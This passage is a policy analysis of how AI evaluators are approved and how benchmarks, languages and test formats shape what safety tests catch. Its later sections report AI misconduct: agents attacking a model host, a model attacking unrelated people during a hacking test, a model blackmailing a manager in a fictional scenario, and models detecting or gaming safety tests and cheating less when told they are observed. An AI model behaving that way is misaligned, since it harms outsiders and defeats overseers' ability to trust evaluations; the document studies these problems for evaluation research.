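CREST, a membership body for cybersecurity testers, has long accredited testing companies and certified individual testers through exams, and it now has a standard for AI testing. Its existing members are likely to find this route to approval easiest. Their experience is useful for testing a chatbot against attacks, such as attempts to trick it into revealing patients' records, but much less useful for judging its medical advice.

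Singapore tried out AI testing before deciding how to approve testers. In a 2025 pilot, its AI Verify Foundation matched 16 specialist testing firms, some of them foreign, with 17 organisations that were using generative AI. The testers had to work out what could go wrong in each application, which is better preparation for writing accreditation rules than discussion without practical experience. But the 16 firms also gained experience and contacts that later applicants will lack.

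In its 2025 roadmap for third-party AI assurance, the British government considered when to start approving evaluators. Early approval could help buyers, who struggle to tell good evaluators from bad ones, but an accreditation body needs an agreed standard to check firms against, and the standards were immature. The government chose to start with the profession, through a code of ethics and a description of the skills evaluators need, which could later support certification or registration of individuals.

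Approving individuals can help small countries. A Swahili-speaking doctor in Nairobi could qualify without first building a company with lawyers and a quality department. But a qualification wouldn't give the doctor access to a model's developer or money for computing, so the doctor might still end up working for one of the large firms.

| Scheme | What is approved | Experience and fees | Foreign evaluators |
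|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | An organisation or person, after a look at their methods | Technical expertise; no minimum record or fee in the law | Not mentioned |
| California, AB 1405 | An auditor, through registration | Suitable skills; fee capped at administrative cost | Not mentioned |
| Illinois | Nobody in advance, but the law regulates the audit | Generally accepted auditing standards | Developer chooses |
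| US discussion draft | An organisation, through a federal licence | For the federal centre to decide | For the federal centre to decide |
| EU scientific panel | An individual expert | Independence and expertise | At most 20% of members |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | A certification firm | Competence in auditing and AI | Yes, through accreditation bodies |

California has not yet designated any IVOs or registered any auditors, and no federal licence exists. The European panel is the largest official group among these schemes, but its members are advisers who can issue alerts, not laboratories that a company could hire.

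### What favours the first evaluators

The legal conditions for entry look mild, at least in California, where an applicant doesn't need 20 years of experience or a local office. Access to models and money for computing are likely to be bigger obstacles. METR investigated after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. TNW reported that METR had to make sense of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages, and used about $400,000 worth of computing services, which OpenAI provided free.

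METR used an OpenAI model to do much of the reading, and a version of that model had taken part in the attack. The investigators couldn't rule out that the model had misled them. OpenAI, the company under investigation, had supplied the evidence, the main tool and the computing. METR had a reputation and an existing relationship with OpenAI, but an unknown evaluator with the same legal status could be refused access. Falling AI prices will help with the cost, but developers will still decide who gets access unless the law gives evaluators a right to it, as Illinois does for its auditors.

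California's consultation rules could also help the first evaluators. When the agency revises its criteria, it must consult existing IVOs and auditors as appropriate, and its working groups must include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Leaving these people out would produce worse rules because they know the subject, but they also have an interest in criteria that resemble what they already do. The agency must also consult consumer groups and universities where appropriate, but the law reserves no place in the working groups for people who use AI in languages other than English.

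The duty to follow widely recognised standards seems the feature of these schemes most likely to entrench a method, while control over access seems most likely to entrench particular firms. Accountants' easier route gives them a smaller advantage, which could grow if California makes audits compulsory. Demand would then jump before many new firms had qualified, as it did when Europe tightened its rules for medical-device certifiers, and companies would turn to firms already on the list.

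California can still influence this through the criteria due in May 2027. They could count work in other languages as relevant experience and accept foreign accreditations. They could also let a university team qualify for one kind of test, such as tests of medical advice in Spanish, without having to prove it can investigate 1,200 rogue agents. The law already allows all of this, so the agency would not need new legislation.

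## Is AI testing already converging on a few tools and datasets?

California's auditors will have to follow widely recognised standards, and most of the first guides let evaluators choose their own questions. The tests that evaluators already use could therefore become the standard by default. Published counts show that many developers use the same small group of tests, alongside a very long list of tests that few developers share. Popular tests of ability last only a few years, but most of their replacements are still in English.

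### The most common tests

Concentration on a few datasets began before chatbots were popular. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) studied 43,140 uses of datasets recorded in Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine-learning research. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of those uses. Koch and colleagues also measured concentration within research tasks, such as face recognition, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. The median task had reached 0.60 by 2020, and concentration had risen by an estimated 0.11 in five years. The rise was smaller in language research, where people more often built new datasets for their own tasks.

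*DataFinder* (2023) similarly found that in every field it covered, more than half of the papers that used public datasets used at least one of the five most popular. But both studies counted training data as well as test data, and researchers who want to publish choose datasets for different reasons than companies that want a certificate.

Developers' own reports are closer to what a buyer sees. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. Some benchmarks recur often, however. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) checked 11 commercial model releases from April 2025 to March 2026. Eight included results for MMLU or its harder version, MMLU-Pro, which consist of exam-style multiple-choice questions in English. The eight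 came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese developer DeepSeek, so the practice isn't only American. Desai and colleagues looked only for the 56 benchmarks in their study, so the releases may have had others in common.

Testing looks much less concentrated in a broader count. *Every Eval Ever* (2026) describes a shared repository with about 230,000 evaluation runs. The most common entry accounts for only 3.5% of them, GPQA (a set of difficult science questions) for 2%, and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite for 0.4%. But six of the most common tests have almost the same number of runs, between 4,574 and 4,662 each. This is probably because a single public leaderboard, the Open LLM Leaderboard, ran all six on nearly 4,600 models. If so, one organisation's choice of tests produced about 12% of all the runs.

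Government evaluators use some of the same tests. According to NIST's *New Report*, NIST demonstrated its statistical method on three benchmarks, two of which (GPQA-Diamond and BIG-Bench Hard) were versions of tests on that leaderboard. Familiar tests are a sensible choice for demonstrating a new method, so NIST wouldn't necessarily choose them to decide whether a model is safe.

Developers have overlapped less in their safety testing. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) examined the releases behind the 50 highest-ranked models on a popular leaderboard in July 2024. Only 16 of the 29 releases reported any safety results in numbers. Together, the 29 used just 14 publicly available safety datasets, six of which appeared only once. The most popular were TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods (eight uses), and BBQ, a multiple-choice test of social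 bias (six). For 11 of the 16, developers also used private data that they didn't disclose. Private tests could make safety testing more varied than it looks, but outsiders can't check whether they cover different languages or dangers.

### The English share of safety research

Röttger and colleagues also reviewed 144 open safety datasets published between June 2018 and December 2024. Of these, 113 (78.5%) were only in English, ten were only in Chinese, and Arabic, Swedish, Hindi, Korean and French had one each. The other 16 combined English with at least one more language. One of these covered 106 languages, but its makers had machine-translated the questions from English. The remaining 143 datasets together covered 31 languages.

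Counting papers gives almost the same figure. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) collected nearly 300 papers from the main language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2024 and removed 28% as irrelevant. About 78% of the rest studied only English, and half of those didn't name the language they had studied.

| Year | English only | Other languages | English-only share |
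|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Research on other languages has therefore grown about as fast as research on English, but from a much lower base. The two 78% figures aren't fully independent, because nearly half the datasets in the first count came from the same conferences as the papers in the second. Neither count extends beyond 2024, so the share may have changed since.

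A newer review suggests that the imbalance remains. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) found that English dominates research on safety benchmarks, on methods for making models safer and on attacks against them, even though the review excluded studies that dealt only with English. But it also excluded papers not written in English, so it could have missed work published in Chinese, for example.

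These figures count datasets and papers, not how often evaluators use the datasets. One good Swahili dataset could help the clinics in Nairobi a lot if evaluators used it routinely.

### Shared software and shared questions

Evaluators can use the same software to run different tests. A program such as Inspect, which the Network's guide gives as an example, sends questions to a model, collects the answers, passes them to a grader and saves a record. The London laboratory could use it to run 1,000 exam questions in English, and a team in Nairobi could run simulated conversations in Swahili.

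At least two well-known third-party evaluators, METR and Apollo Research, have adopted Inspect. There seems to be no public count of its users. Its rivals include Stanford University's HELM and lm-eval-harness. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from all three frameworks, using existing converters that put their records into one format. Such converters make it easier to leave a framework, because an evaluator can still use its old records. They provide some of the compatibility that Katz and Shapiro expected firms with large networks to resist. But they can't convert a score on one set of questions into a score on another.

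Shared software could also help explain why organisations report different scores for the same model on the same benchmark. Reuel and colleagues found 181 cases in which more than one organisation had reported the same measure on the same benchmark for the same model, and the scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of them. Different settings may explain much of this, but it is hard to check because 96.5% of all the results lacked basic details, such as the maximum answer length or how much randomness the evaluator allowed. Software that saves these details automatically would make results easier to compare without making everyone ask the same questions.

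The main worry is therefore convergence on the same questions and graders. If every evaluator used Inspect, a bug in it could affect all of them, but they could still look for different failures in different languages.

### When people treat a score as fact

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that a popular benchmark can come to define what it was meant to measure. The benchmark's makers first decide which answers are right or acceptable. Developers then use the scores to choose which model to improve, and buyers use them to choose which model to use. Journalists and regulators repeat the scores, and eventually people treat a high score as the meaning of "safe" or "accurate", without asking how the makers defined those words.

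Branford and Kraft's main example is RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 benchmark. A model continues the beginning of a sentence, and an outside program, Perspective API, rates how offensive the result is. Branford and Kraft say this became the accepted way to measure toxic language despite the program's known biases. Perspective API's supplier is due to close it, so evaluators who relied on this de facto standard will have to find a replacement whether or not they are ready to switch.

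Famous tests can become entrenched without anyone behaving badly. If they cover mostly English and Western subjects, a developer that pays for good Swahili medical data will see little improvement in its scores. Fewer developers will then collect such data, and researchers who write Swahili tests will get less attention. Branford and Kraft add that multilingual benchmarks are usually translations or adaptations of English ones.

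This account is plausible, but it relies on selected examples and doesn't measure how often benchmarks gain this status. Developers also have reasons to look beyond a leaderboard. A company with millions of customers in Indonesia would lose money if its chatbot spoke bad Indonesian, even if it scored well on MMLU.

Desai and colleagues ran 56 benchmarks on 53 models and compared the resulting rankings. The ranking by accuracy on BBQ, a bias benchmark, was closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. A better BBQ score may therefore reflect better reasoning rather than less bias. Yet three of the 11 recent releases used BBQ accuracy to report on bias, and two of those included no other bias test.

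### How quickly developers drop a test

Benchmarks for ability wear out quickly, which counts against the idea that the first ones are locked in. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. They compare the best and fifth-best scores with the uncertainty in the difference:

R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of the difference

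saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are almost tied and near 0 when they are clearly different. If the best model gets 92% on 1,000 questions and the fifth-best gets 90%, the index is about 0.93. If the fifth-best gets 82%, it is about 0.24. Akhtar and colleagues counted a benchmark as saturated if its index was 0.7 or higher. Of the 60 benchmarks they studied, 29 were saturated, including 42.9% of those less than two years old.

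The exact share depends heavily on how the formula counts questions. It uses the square root of the number of questions to keep very large tests from dominating the results, so 1,000 questions count as about 32. With the full 1,000, the index for the two-point gap would be about 0.09, and the benchmark wouldn't count as saturated. When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number, the benchmarks ranked in a similar order, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories.

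Developers' own choices are firmer evidence. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that developers report no scores on MMLU or on MATH-500, a mathematics test, for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and other leading models. In recent reports, developers favour harder tests, such as GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam and ARC-AGI. OpenAI also stopped using SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming tests, partly because its grading was unreliable. Developers can thus drop a test that nearly all of them used within a year or so, without a committee having to revise anything.

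The Indian developers still report scores on MMLU and MATH-500, where their models do best. This looks a little like Chile and India using the European driving cycle after Europe had dropped it, though the developers may just be publishing their most flattering results. Either way, a buyer comparing an Indian model with a leading American one may find few recent scores that they share.

The replacements have changed in form more than in language:

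| Test | Language | What the model has to do |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | English | Choose from four answers |
| MMLU-Pro | English | Choose from up to ten answers |
| GPQA Diamond | English | Choose from four answers |
| Humanity's Last Exam | English | Mostly give short answers |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Almost none | Complete patterns of coloured squares |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Almost none | Work out how to play unfamiliar games |

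None of these would show the clinics in Nairobi how a model handles Swahili. Saturation also gives little reason to change the format of tests. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between tests with fixed options and tests with free answers, so a harder multiple-choice test can be as good a replacement for a saturated test as a simulated conversation. Multilingual benchmarks in their sample were 33 months old on average, compared with 49 months for English-only ones. This may be a sign of change, but the researchers had deliberately added multilingual tests to the sample.

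Safety tests seem to change more slowly than ability tests. In the 2024 count by Röttger and colleagues, the five most popular open safety datasets all dated from 2020 or 2022, although more than two thirds of the available ones had appeared since the start of 2023. Anthropic still used one of the five, BBQ, in February 2026. Competition may be one reason, since a developer wants a harder mathematics test when its model no longer stands out on the old one but gains little from replacing a bias test on which its model looks good. The evidence is thin because it rests on a handful of datasets, but it suggests that turnover in famous ability tests is a poor guide to turnover in safety tests.

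### Five evaluators with the same blind spot

A second evaluation adds protection only if it could find something that the first one missed. Suppose five evaluators test the Dublin chatbot, and each has a 60% chance of finding a certain flaw. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one finds it is

1 − 0.4⁵ ≈ 0.99

or 99%. If all five run exactly the same test and score it in the same way, they find the flaw together or miss it together, and the chance stays at 60%.

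Real evaluators fall between these two cases. If the five use two independent tests between them, the chance is 84%, and with three it is 94%. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the second and third tests, so the evaluators don't all need different ones. A regulator could require one common test to make results comparable, and let each evaluator add one of its own.

Tests with different names may still overlap a lot. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same stated purpose often ranked models quite differently, so evaluators who choose different ones probably don't miss exactly the same problems. But among tests of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, the rankings depended more on whether an AI model graded the answers than on what the tests were supposed to measure. Evaluators who write their own questions could therefore still miss the same flaw if their automated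 graders make the same mistake.

When many evaluators use the same test, its errors also affect all their results. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI agent to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults, such as wrong answers or unclear instructions, in 42.2% of safety tasks and 41.5% of medical ones. It raised some false alarms, so the true shares may be lower. Even if half of its reports were wrong, about a fifth of the tasks in each field would have a major fault.

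It is hard to tell how many independent checks a typical model gets. Reuel and colleagues found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark in their data. This could mean that hardly anyone checks anyone else's work, or that different parties run different tests on the same model. The way the figure is calculated makes the second explanation more likely.

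Language is where evaluators are most likely to fail together. Suppose the flaw appears only in Swahili. Each of the five has a 5% chance of testing in Swahili at all and, if it does, a 60% chance of finding the flaw. That gives each evaluator a 3% chance, and the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.97⁵ ≈ 0.14

or 14%, even though they work independently. A single evaluator that always tests in Swahili would have a 60% chance. For this flaw, the clinics in Nairobi would gain more from one Swahili test than from any number of English ones.

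## Experiments on what a test in one language or format misses

A Swahili test would help the clinics in Nairobi only if the chatbot behaves differently in Swahili. Experiments have found that models behave differently when the language or format of a test changes, though the best multilingual experiments used models from 2024.

### The Network's joint tests

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has run three joint tests. The American, British and Singaporean institutes led the first in late 2024 as a proof of concept, according to the Network's *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*. That test used one model, Meta's Llama 3.1.

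Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, much more informative test, with help from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The institutes tested two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages: Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu (Vij, Chua and colleagues, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2026).

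The full set had 699 prompts per language: 251 were attempts to trick the model into ignoring its instructions, and the rest concerned privacy, intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. A third model graded the answers, then people who knew the language did, and the human grade was used when the two differed. An answer was acceptable if it was relevant and didn't help anyone do harm.

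The Network didn't reveal which model was which. On average, model A gave unacceptable answers about 15% of the time and model B about 26%. Results were slightly worse in most languages than in English, and the gap was never more than about 15 percentage points. Results in Mandarin and Japanese were also worse, so the problem affects languages with plenty of training text as well as those with little.

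The size of the gap depended on the type of harm. Attempts to trick the models succeeded most often, and in Japanese, Korean and Swahili at least one model gave acceptable answers only about half the time. On privacy, however, the models did worse in English than in several other languages, so a test that left out English would also have missed failures. The English score was 8 points behind the best of those languages for model A and 14 points behind for model B.

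The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models' scores differed by up to 31 points within a single category. If the Dublin company were choosing between these models, an English test might not show a difference that large.

A 10-point gap on the full set is unlikely to be due to chance, because the margin of error with 699 prompts is under 3 points. But some categories had only 100 prompts, which gives a margin of about 7 points. Most languages also had only one run and few reviewers.

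Cantonese seems to have been an exception. The Canadian reviewers found that answers were about as likely to be acceptable only in English as only in Cantonese. However, they used only 148 prompts and none of the attempts to trick the model, which caused the most trouble in other languages.

The third joint test, in 2025, evaluated agents. Its main purpose was to work out how institutes should run such tests, so its results are weaker evidence about the models.

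### Model, translation or grader?

A low score in Swahili could come from the model, the translated questions or the grader. The cause matters because a developer has to fix the model, whereas an evaluator can fix the questions or the grader.

There is good evidence that the models themselves behaved differently across languages. In more than 80% of the cases where the English and non-English verdicts disagreed, the two answers differed in content, so inconsistent reviewers can't explain most of the gap. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Swahili and Telugu, the models sometimes gave a warning and then provided part of the harmful information.

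Some of these failures showed a lack of ability more than a lack of safeguards. Someone asked one model in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was a certain person's biological father. The model answered in almost incomprehensible Telugu about a film star, then added several sentences in English about where the actress Reese Witherspoon was born. This answer isn't dangerous in the usual sense, but it also doesn't show that the model would protect anyone's privacy. The Network added a "not applicable" label for cases like this.

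Translation caused problems even though native speakers checked it. The Canadian team found that translation software often confused Cantonese with Mandarin, so a native speaker had to rewrite much of the text. English names left in a translated question could also affect the answer. Some questions didn't make sense as tests of misuse because the team had written them for Hong Kong but judged the answers under Canadian law. A model can give a different answer because a translated question means something different, so the 80% figure doesn't rule out translation as a cause.

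Translation errors can also happen inside the product. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* describes a warning from a UN scientific panel that machines have mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides. Such an error could give a good model a low score if it happened while an evaluator was preparing a test, or lead a patient to take the wrong thing if it happened in the Dublin chatbot. An evaluator who corrects every machine translation before a test without saying so might therefore remove the errors that patients would meet.

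The automated grader was least reliable in a language with a lot of training text:

| Language | Answers on which the grader and people disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili | 5% or less each |

Swahili's place in the last row is better news for the clinics than one might expect, but a low rate of disagreement doesn't mean that the grader catches dangerous answers. If 5 of 100 answers are dangerous and the grader accepts all 100, it disagrees with people on only 5% but misses every dangerous answer. An evaluator should therefore also report, for each language, the share of failures found by people that the grader caught.

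The grader and the human reviewer disagreed most often about answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. One user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a lock of hair from a man they identified by name and address. The model's answer described what condition the hair should be in and suggested consulting a lawyer. The grader accepted the answer because of the warning, but the human reviewer thought it would help the user run the test.

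In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models often steered the user towards something legal rather than refuse bluntly, which would seem impolite. A simple grader that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would count many of these answers as compliance and make the models look less safe than they were.

Graders can also make a model look better than it is. In 2023 Rishav Hada and colleagues at Microsoft compared GPT-4's grades with 20,000 human judgements in eight languages. GPT-4 tended to give higher scores than people, especially in low-resource languages and those not written in the Latin alphabet. A newer grader may not have the same bias, but the Network's results are a reason to check.

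A doctor who speaks both languages could separate the three causes with fairly little work. Suppose the chatbot gets 40 low marks in Swahili. The doctor could first look for questions with faulty translations, and might find 10. The doctor could then read the other 30 answers, and might find that the grader had misread 5. The remaining 25 would be failures of the chatbot. The doctor should also read a sample of the answers that passed, since the grader may have missed some failures.

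### Questions that suit another place

Even a perfectly translated test can require knowledge of another country. In *Global MMLU* (2024), Shivalika Singh and colleagues examined 2,850 questions from MMLU, a widely used English exam, and found that 28% required knowledge of a particular culture, such as its laws or history. Of the questions that required geographical knowledge, about 85% concerned North America or Europe. A Swahili translation of these questions would partly measure how much a model knows about the United States.

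Singh and colleagues also ranked models separately on questions that depended on culture and on those that didn't, and the two rankings differed. A buyer choosing a model for Nairobi could therefore pick the wrong one by relying on a flawlessly translated test.

*AfriMed-QA* (2024) instead kept the language the same and changed the place, using about 15,000 English medical questions from more than 60 medical schools in 16 African countries. Models did clearly worse on the multiple-choice questions than on those from the American medical licensing exam. The American questions have been online for longer, so models may have been trained on more of them. Still, the result suggests that a chatbot could struggle to help patients in Nairobi even if they write perfect English.

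The Singaporean government agency IMDA and the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran a red-teaming exercise in November and December 2024, according to Singapore AISI. Participants from nine Asian countries tried to get four models to produce cultural stereotypes. About 70% of the confirmed cases were in Asian languages and the rest were in English. That share depends partly on how often people tried each language, so it doesn't show that the models were more than twice as biased in the Asian languages. The exercise is better evidence that local testers can recognise problems that outsiders would overlook, such as an insult that depends on local attitudes to a particular province.

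Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) didn't run an experiment, but they make a broader argument about place in *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*. They point out that only 40% of health facilities in sub-Saharan Africa have reliable electricity. The region has 1.55 doctors, nurses and midwives per 1,000 people, compared with the 4.45 the World Health Organization considers necessary. Advice to see a doctor today may earn full marks on a test in London but be useless to a family who live two days' journey from the nearest doctor. Ireri and colleagues also want tests to include realistic habits of speech, such as switching between languages mid-conversation.

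They concluded that AI models were unlikely to go wrong in distinctively African ways, because models everywhere use the same basic designs and training methods. They thought an unfamiliar language or setting was more likely to expose a fault that the model already has. If that is right, a Swahili test could also help users in other countries by revealing a weakness that English tests don't trigger.

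### Whether newer models have closed the gap

Newer models score much higher in languages other than English. OpenAI translated MMLU to test GPT-4 in 2023, and the model scored 85.5% in English, 78.5% in Swahili and 62% in Telugu. In 2025, GPT-5 scored about 91% in Spanish, 88% in Swahili and 81% in Yoruba on a later set of translations by professional translators. The translations differ, so the two models' scores aren't strictly comparable, but GPT-5 scored only about 3 points lower in Swahili than in Spanish, though still about 10 points lower in Yoruba.

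Safeguards have also improved, at least against obvious misuse. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of a set of dangerous requests in English and to about half of them in the low-resource language where it did worst. In late 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 responded safely to more than 99% of clearly harmful requests in a few widely spoken languages. Harder requests might still expose differences between languages.

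The gap that matters most to the clinics is harder to judge, because the Network's multilingual test covered models released in 2024, and no one seems to have published a comparable test of the leading models of late 2026 in Swahili, Yoruba or Telugu. The gap has probably narrowed, given how much the models' knowledge has improved. But a model can write fluent Swahili and still give dangerous advice, so an evaluator would have to check whether its advice is safe.

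### How one overall score hides a failure

Suppose that the Dublin chatbot gives dangerous answers to 1% of English questions and 8% of Swahili ones. A regulator allows at most 2%. If 95% of the test is in English, the overall rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 8% = 1.35%

and the chatbot passes. Swahili questions would have to make up more than a seventh of the test before the overall rate went above 2%. If 60% of the messages in Nairobi were in Swahili, patients there would actually get dangerous answers 5.2% of the time.

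A separate Swahili score would reveal the problem. A test of 1,000 questions would include 50 in Swahili, and the model would fail 4 of those on average.

Finding a first sign of trouble takes even fewer questions. With an 8% failure rate, the chance of seeing at least one failure in 36 questions is

1 − 0.92³⁶ ≈ 0.95

or 95%. This is within the reach of almost any clinic. It also fits the advice of INESIA, the French institute, which UK AISI describes. When time and money are short, INESIA recommends starting with a lightweight test to see whether there is any reason to look further.

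However, one failure in 36 wouldn't prove that the chatbot breaks the 2% limit. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 1% would have a 30% chance of failing at least once. To be confident, the evaluator could use 200 questions. An 8% result would then have a margin of error of about 4 points, so the true rate would almost certainly be above 2%. Passing all 36 would also leave some doubt, because a chatbot with a 5% failure rate would pass them all about one time in six.

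### Where language matters less

Language makes little difference to some tests. An evaluator testing whether a model can break into a computer can check whether the attack works, and much of the task is computer code. Language also matters little in many mathematics problems and in puzzles with coloured squares.

It may also matter less when the aim is to find the most dangerous thing a model can do. A criminal who speaks Swahili can translate a request into English and translate the answer back. The danger therefore depends on the model's ability in its best language, which is usually English. If a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon when asked in English, it is unlikely to be able to when asked in Swahili.

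Safeguards, by contrast, should be judged by the model's weakest language, because a person with bad intentions needs only one language in which the model fails to refuse. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests in English and 85% in another language. An English test would correctly measure what the model can do but greatly overstate how well its safeguards prevent misuse. An evaluator could test dangerous abilities in English and spend the money saved on testing refusals in other languages.

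A test can also favour rich countries through its pass mark. OpenAI and Anthropic define the most severe harm partly as economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. Ireri and colleagues calculate that a loss of $200 billion would be about 6% of Britain's annual output but about 150% of Kenya's, so a disaster could ruin Kenya's economy without reaching the threshold. Ireri and colleagues propose setting the threshold at 5% of a country's annual output instead, or about $6.5 billion for Kenya.

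### From exam questions to conversations and agents

Changing a test's format can make an even bigger difference than changing its language. The experiment most relevant to the Dublin company is by Andrew Bean and colleagues at Oxford, who studied 1,298 people in Britain. Each person read descriptions of a medical problem and decided what might be wrong and what to do. Some used one of three language models, and the others used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

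When the researchers gave the descriptions directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 35% of cases, which was no better than the people without them. The models alone chose the right next step 56% of the time, and people using them did so less than 45% of the time. Users left out important details and didn't always recognise the right suggestion when the model gave it.

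This is strong evidence that a high exam score can be a very poor predictor of how patients will fare, because the experiment assigned people at random and used the same medical problems throughout. Its models date from 2024, and a newer model may be better at asking follow-up questions. But part of the failure came from what people typed and how they read the answers, which no multiple-choice test would reveal.

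Another weakness of multiple-choice questions is that the options give away information. In 2024 Nishant Balepur and colleagues gave language models only the answer options from several tests, without the questions, and the models still usually did better than a simple baseline guess. A chatbot advising a patient has no list of possible diagnoses to choose from.

Models can do worse in long conversations even without human error. In 2025, Philippe Laban and colleagues gave 15 models the same tasks both with all the instructions at once and with the instructions spread over several messages. Performance was 39% lower on average when the instructions were spread out. The models often guessed early and then failed to recover when new information contradicted the guess. A mother who mentions a fever first and a stiff neck only later could run into this problem.

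In Singapore's red-teaming exercise, though, more than 80% of the stereotypes appeared after a single prompt, so a short test in the right language would find most of the stereotypes that a long one would. A benchmark can also vary language and format together. RealityTest, which UK AISI released in June 2026, measures whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when users ask, and it covers five languages in both text and speech. Speech could matter a lot in Nairobi, where some patients might prefer to send voice messages.

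Test results can also change when a model acts as an agent instead of chatting. In 2024 Priyanshu Kumar and colleagues found that models which refused harmful requests in a chat often carried them out when they controlled a web browser. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that during one of UK AISI's hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with the task. When the researchers recreated the situation, the model often went ahead with the attack even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. A test made up only of questions would have missed the problem in those cases.

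If the Dublin company later lets its chatbot book appointments or order medicine, a good score on a conversation test won't show that the chatbot does these things safely, and the Network's first guide won't help an evaluator check.

### Models that suspect a test

Models increasingly write in their reasoning that they may be being tested. Before Claude Mythos 5.2's release, UK AISI found that the model considered this possibility in 96% of runs of one test, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that an evaluator was reading its reasoning. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) treats such behaviour as part of a wider decline in how easily people can oversee AI systems. Some of the changes came faster than the researchers expected, according to the institute's technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI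 Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026).

The 96% figure doesn't mean that the model behaved differently in 96% of runs, because a model can suspect it is being tested and still act as it otherwise would. Anthropic's own audit used a stricter measure, which looked inside the model for signs that a belief about being tested had affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that Mythos 5.2 met this standard in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But Anthropic said little about how the model's behaviour changed or whether it improved.

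*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported in June that Chinese models' awareness of being tested had risen from almost nothing to near the American level within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) says the research company Neo Research found this awareness in Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

A model may behave well in a test and badly afterwards. In 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 a fictional office job where it could blackmail a manager. The model did so in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The researchers didn't control what the model believed, so something else about those runs could explain part of the difference.

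*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), from OpenAI, found a gap in the other direction. All six models studied did worse in safety tests than on similar decisions in real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it the test's purpose changed its results a lot, improving them if the stated purpose was correct and worsening them if it was wrong. The models that most often guessed the purpose incorrectly had the largest gaps.

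A small experiment on Anthropic's Fable 5.2 seems to conflict with this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put the model in a situation where it could cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when she added a line to the instructions explaining that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The rate for the earlier Fable 5.1 hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. The two findings may be compatible, because the added line revealed what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a benchmark. The experiment took only a couple of days and this comparison covered one situation, so the result is preliminary.

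If a model's behaviour depends more on recognising a test's purpose than on knowing it is being tested, a widely adopted format could become a problem. A model that has read thousands of questions from BBQ, a bias test that many developers use, may recognise a new one and infer that the evaluator wants to measure bias. A home-made test in an unusual form would reveal less about its purpose. This is a reasonable inference from the OpenAI experiment, but no study seems to have shown directly that wide use of a format makes models more suspicious.

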